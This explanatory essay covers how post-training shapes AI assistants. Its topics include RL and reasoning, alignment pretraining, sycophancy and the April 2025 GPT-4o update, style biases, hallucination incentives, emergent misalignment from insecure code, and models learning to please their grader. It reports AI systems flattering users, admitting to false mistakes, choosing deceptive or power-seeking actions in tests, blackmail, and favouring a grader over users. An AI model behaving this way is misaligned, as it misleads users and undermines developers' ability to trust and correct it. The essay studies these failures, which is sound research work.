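Suppose a base model solves each of two problems one time in a hundred, and reinforcement learning makes it solve the first every time and the second never. Its average on a single attempt rises from 1 to 50 per cent. But with 256 attempts, the base model has a 92 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only one. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that real base models also catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly helps a model find solutions in fewer attempts when it could already find them.

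Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, asked how many of a base model's token choices have to change to produce the gains from reinforcement learning. Training Qwen3-4B-Base this way raised its accuracy on 120 competition maths problems from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This was the case at about 4 per cent of tokens, or some 250 in an average answer. These substitutions raised accuracy to 18.4 per cent, and so produced 90.5 per cent of the gain from training.

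Part of that gain came from opening with "Alright", as the trained model nearly always did. Forcing the base model to begin the same way raised its accuracy to 13.2 per cent, and tokens borrowed from the trained model later in the answer added another 5.2 points. The gain depended on both which token the trained model produced and when. The trained model wrote "Wait" about six times per answer and the base model hardly ever did, but inserting such words by fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. Using the base model's own top token where the two models disagreed, instead of the trained model's, recovered only a little of it.

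With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent. Training had made the model's answers more alike, while the mixture kept more of the base model's variety. This fits the view that reinforcement learning redirects existing abilities. But the mixture had to run the trained model at every step, and each token taken from it affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The mixture's answers were almost twice as long as the base model's. Knowing which 250 tokens to change may be an ability that the base model lacked.

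*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, by contrast, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning ability. It accepts that standard training often fails to expand the set of problems a base model can solve in many attempts, and can even shrink it. It attributes this to the problems the model never solves, which provide no training signal even though they are where new ways of reasoning are most needed. The paper proposes a curriculum, which arranges the training tasks so that rewards become informative again.

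If a model solves a problem one time in 10,000, a group of eight attempts has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of containing a success. If practice on related, easier problems raises the rate to one in ten, the chance rises to 57 per cent and training on the original problem can begin. Each stage strengthens something the model can already just about do, but after several stages it may solve problems that it almost never solved at the start.

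The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A base model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would write almost any proof. Whether an ability is new therefore depends on how many attempts researchers allow. For a user who asks once, a rise from one success in 10,000 to one in two is in practice a new ability. There is good evidence that ordinary training runs on small models only redirect abilities the models already have, but it doesn't establish a limit on what longer runs with better-chosen problems can do.

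### When pretraining already shapes the assistant

All these comparisons treat the base model as a fixed starting point with knowledge but no particular character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Alignment Pretraining* by varying the text about AI in the pretraining data. They pretrained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

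The researchers then described a situation to each model, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions. In one case, the assistant is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The "unseen" questions below came from textbooks for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents.

| What the base model read about AI | Bad choices, questions covered by the documents | Bad choices, unseen questions |
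|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. The improvement also carried over to the unseen questions, so the model had not just memorised the right choices. The bad examples had a smaller effect, which did not carry over to those questions.

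All four models then went through the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When instructed in a system message to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still made the bad choice on 34 per cent of the covered questions, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily correct behaviour that a model represents clearly.

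The post-training safety data was mostly about misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. Post-training aimed at the same risks might have narrowed the gap further. Picking one of two described actions is also an easier test than behaving well over a long task. In OpenAI's experiment with documents about well-behaved AIs, little difference remained in such tasks after further training on reasoning. Tice and colleagues' result is therefore stronger evidence about what a model predicts an AI assistant will do than about how the model will act as an agent.

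Even so, pretraining and post-training both contribute to an assistant's character and its skills. The two stages are also hard to separate in practice. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding the documents only in the last 10 per cent of base model training, and the average score across seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. A developer could therefore train an existing base model on the documents without restarting pretraining.

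## How do flaws in the data show up in an assistant's behaviour?

Post-training can unintentionally teach an assistant to flatter people, pad its answers or guess when it doesn't know. These habits often begin as a slight tendency in people's judgments or a gap in a scoring rule. Training rewards the tendency repeatedly, so it can become much stronger in the assistant than it was in the data.

### Agreeing with the user

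A user asks GPT-4 which country produced the most rice in 2020, and it correctly answers China. When the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 apologises and changes its answer to India. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They use "sycophancy" to mean seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistake, and they found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When users challenged its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. The assistants also gave a poem or an argument more praise if the user claimed to have written it.

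All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause in 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's views. They then used the features to predict people's choices:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if answer $B$ does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. No feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views was consistently among the features with the largest effect, although people also favoured truthful answers. An answer that agreed with the user would therefore be preferred to an equally good one that disagreed at most about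 56 times in 100.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, it usually scored higher than the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the false answer still won 45 per cent of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each false answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score on another reward model.

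Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, while using that reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers reduced others. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training probably contributed too. Putting a request for truthful answers before the conversation in the reward model's input led it to select less sycophantic answers.

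### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's system message on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

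Votes can be a useful signal, but giving them too much weight can make an assistant favour flattery. In an invented example, a user plans to leave a job to start a badly thought-out business. The main reward gives a candid reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the reward based on votes gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If votes make up 40 per cent of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.60. If they make up 60 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.58.

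OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. None of those required for release measured sycophancy. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, which were the same kind of feedback that had probably helped cause the problem. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had already concluded that it relied too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

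### How much of the flattery comes from human judgments?

Users are often right, so agreeing with them is often appropriate. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to measure how much the answers in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. The grader's judgements matched people's about 92 per cent of the time.

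| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Difference between more and less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early assistants | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with correct factual claims. Arena was an exception for false claims about morals and relationships, where the difference was +23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. So some datasets reward flattery on subjects where a user may need correction, even though people don't prefer it everywhere. A reward model could also learn to reward agreement in general from cases where the user was right.

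AI judges can also introduce flaws. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values and selected 20 that might lead an AI judge to reward flattery, including supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a small Llama model against rubrics that either emphasised one of these values or played it down. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than the others. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it, so the result shows that a well-meant rubric can increase flattery, but not that most do.

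The largest effect came after training, from adding a profile of the user just before the question. This raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. A conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even if that person was not the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend recruiting more representative judges and balancing the kinds of claim in the data. These steps could reduce the pressure to agree that comes from preference data, but developers also need to test assistants with the profiles and memories the assistants use in practice.

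### Long answers, lists and jargon

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured the effect of style by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible. In one pair, a plain sentence says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress, and the padded version says much the same at several times the length. The researchers tested four reward models and three AI judges on such pairs, and had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

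The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5 per cent of the time and the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time. People liked the lists too, and the models' choices differed from the human majority's on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, the models' choices differed from people's on more than half the pairs.

The training data suggests why a reward model might favour jargon. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that one 54.4 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a lead of 0.18 in the score. A reward model that had learned nothing else would always score the answer with jargon higher, even though people had preferred the other nearly half the time. People may also have chosen some of those answers for their content rather than their jargon. When the researchers isolated the effect of jargon,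 people liked it less than the training data suggested.

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the fault and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Training on these pairs reduced the reward models' preference for jargon and padding. The average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, and scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1 points), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery, because the training overcorrected.

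Better data can therefore reduce a stylistic bias, but developers must know how much of the stylistic feature people want. The experiment corrected reward models but did not use them to train an assistant. The results also suggest caution about replacing people with AI judges, because the AI judges chose the flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

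### Why assistants repeat themselves

Ask an assistant for a joke about coffee five times, and it may tell the same one every time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame part of this repetition on people's liking for familiar text. They model the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

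Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's real usefulness, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a base model, used to measure how typical the text is. The constant $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, and $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt. To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from NVIDIA's HelpSteer that people had rated equally correct, and checked whether the more typical answer was rated as more helpful. It tended to be, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

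If developers train an assistant on this reward with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best possible assistant is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. If we take $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$ for illustration, $\gamma$ is 3. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100 per cent gives 78, 17 and 5 per cent, so the third joke becomes much rarer even if no judge dislikes it.

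Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. The user asks for five jokes with the probability of each, and the model writes a varied list. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports that this method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and restores two-thirds of the base model's variety. Part of the gain comes from simply asking for a list. On a four-point scale, people rated the variety of jokes at 1.83 for direct requests, 2.93 for a plain list of five and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. For poems, the plain list raised the rating less, from 1.90 to 2.07, and adding probabilities raised it more, to 2.39.

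The method also doesn't fix the model's ordinary answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts whose possible answers should all be equally likely. More than 94 per cent of requests produced the same option. On some prompts, the gap in the model's internal scores exceeded 14, which corresponds to odds of more than a million to one. Raising the randomness setting can't overcome a gap that large.

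Researchers disagree about which stage of training reduces the variety of a model's output. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites other work that found the largest loss during fine-tuning in some model families and during DPO in others.

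Skobelev and colleagues also dispute that language models are bound to lack variety. They measure the chance that two independent answers coincide and divide the model's figure by that of the people it should resemble:

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

Here $q(a)$ and $p(a)$ are the shares of answer $a$ among the model's answers and the people's. If people divide equally among four answers, two people picked at random give the same answer 25 per cent of the time. A model that gives one answer 70 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent each gives the same answer twice 52 per cent of the time, so $R$ is 52/25, or about 2. On three large social surveys, three of the four small models tested started with a typical $R$ between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real people's answers, all four had an $R$ close to 1. On programming problems, some models started with too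 much variety, and fine-tuning corrected that too.

More data from varied human writers can therefore restore variety where developers know what range of answers they want. This does not refute Zhang and colleagues' account. Skobelev and colleagues accept that collecting more comparisons does not remove a bias in preference data, because the reward itself is higher for typical answers.

### Rewards for guessing

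A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always has the higher expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose data and training methods partly by their results on such tests, so a method that makes a model more honest can appear to make the model worse.

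OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row subtracts one point for each wrong answer per 100 questions.

| | GPT-5 Thinking Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer given | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty | −4 | −51 |

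By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the price of a mistake. The instructions ask it to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

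This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. When $t$ is 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is three points. A model that is 60 per cent sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, while one that is 90 per cent sure would gain 0.6.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of stating the scoring rule in the instructions, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a precaution in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers conflict. Under ordinary grading, the precaution reduced errors but also lowered accuracy. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, it raised the score at every penalty. Without the precaution, stating the rule was not enough to make the models cautious. All four scored below zero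 when they lost three or nine points per mistake, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The same incentive exists in training with verifiable rewards, where a wrong answer and "I don't know" usually both get zero. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewards of this kind made a Llama model more accurate but stopped it from admitting ignorance at all. One correction is to give 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one, but early in training this can teach the model to decline too readily and stop improving. If a model gets a hard question wrong in six of eight attempts and declines in the other two, the average reward is −0.75, so under GRPO each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73, as large as that of the two correct solutions in the earlier example. Such groups are common early in training.

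The size of the reward for declining to answer matters. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) finds that moderate rewards can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *KARL* adapts training to what the model knows. Both change the reward but not the questions, and neither removes two causes of wrong answers. In pretraining, a model learns the form of a biography or a birthday without reliably learning every fact. Demonstrations full of unfamiliar facts can then teach it to answer even when it doesn't know.

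### Whose judgments count

The judgments used to train InstructGPT came from a small group of labellers working mostly in English. The obvious remedy is to ask more people in more places, as was done in five countries for the Community Alignment dataset. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, 66 per cent of its comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi, Portuguese, French and Italian. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can tell disagreement between people from differences between prompts.

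A broader group of judges can't express its preferences if all the answers are alike. Suppose a user asks whether to accept a job abroad or stay near ageing parents, and four sampled answers all recommend following one's ambitions. A judge who puts family first can only pick the best-worded answer, and the reward model learns nothing about family. *Cultivating Pluralism* found that models' usual answers are too similar to reveal many differences between people. The study therefore generated sets of answers that were meant to differ from one another, and training methods learned people's varied preferences better from these than from ordinary samples.

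The preference for agreement almost vanished in the Community Alignment data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that the datasets differ in their questions and instructions as well as their judges. They measured the judgments but did not train an assistant on them, so this result doesn't prove that an assistant trained on Community Alignment would flatter less.

Better data also does not settle how to combine people's judgments. Skobelev and colleagues cite a proof that a reward model trained on a mixed group in effect applies the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. Suppose 55 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 45 per cent rank them B, C, A. Most people prefer A to B. But A wins 55 per cent of its comparisons and B wins 72.5 per cent, because everyone prefers B to C, so the reward model gives B the highest score. B may be a reasonable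 compromise, but the scores do not show that the majority would have chosen A. More representative labellers make the inputs fairer, but a single score still has to favour some labellers' preferences over others'.

### When a narrow fault spreads

Faulty examples can affect behaviour far outside their subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned assistants on about 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The assistants learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. GPT-4o did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of these questions. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

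Two comparisons narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained on secure code, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to produce it. The effect also did not appear when the insecure code was presented as educational. When a teacher asks for code to show students a vulnerability, the same insecure code is a helpful answer. The model therefore learns from how the reply relates to the request, as well as from the code.

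One explanation, which fits the earlier essay by Marks, Lindsey and Olah, is that the examples change which character the model plays. An assistant that hides a flaw in a customer's program is careless or malicious, and such a character would probably give bad advice on other subjects too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* puts more emphasis on the examples eroding earlier safety training, so that suppressed bad behaviour comes back. The two explanations are compatible, since weakening the trained character may let another one take over. The first accounts more easily for the educational version of the data, which contains the same vulnerabilities but does not spoil the assistant's behaviour.

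Developers can respond by removing faulty answers or by explaining in the prompt why an answer contains a fault. Filtering by subject would not be enough, because programming exercises don't look like hostile advice. Good examples can also improve behaviour in situations they don't cover. Kutasov and colleagues, for instance, reduced blackmail by training a model on advice about users' ethical dilemmas.

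### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, so a model could learn to predict what its grader will reward and produce that. This is hard to detect when the grader and the user prefer the same thing. For example, a model that has learned that graders reward a certain style of code may write in that style to earn the reward, or because it has inferred that users like the style too.

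In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents that taught it that the grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. They then observed which preference the model followed. Because the model learned about these preferences before the test, the prompt didn't need to mention a grader.

Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Later versions sided more with the grader. Since the versions came from a single run, differences between models can't explain the trend, and reinforcement learning itself is the likely cause. But the run included no safety training, so the result doesn't show how strongly a released assistant would favour a grader over its users.

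A more accurate grader would make a model's tendency to follow its grader less harmful, because earning a high grade would more often require doing the task well. The tendency might not weaken, though, because a model that follows its grader can behave perfectly wherever the grader is right, and training will keep rewarding it. Ordinary test scores can't show whether a change in data or training reduces the tendency, but the study by Højmark and colleagues gives developers a way to measure this.
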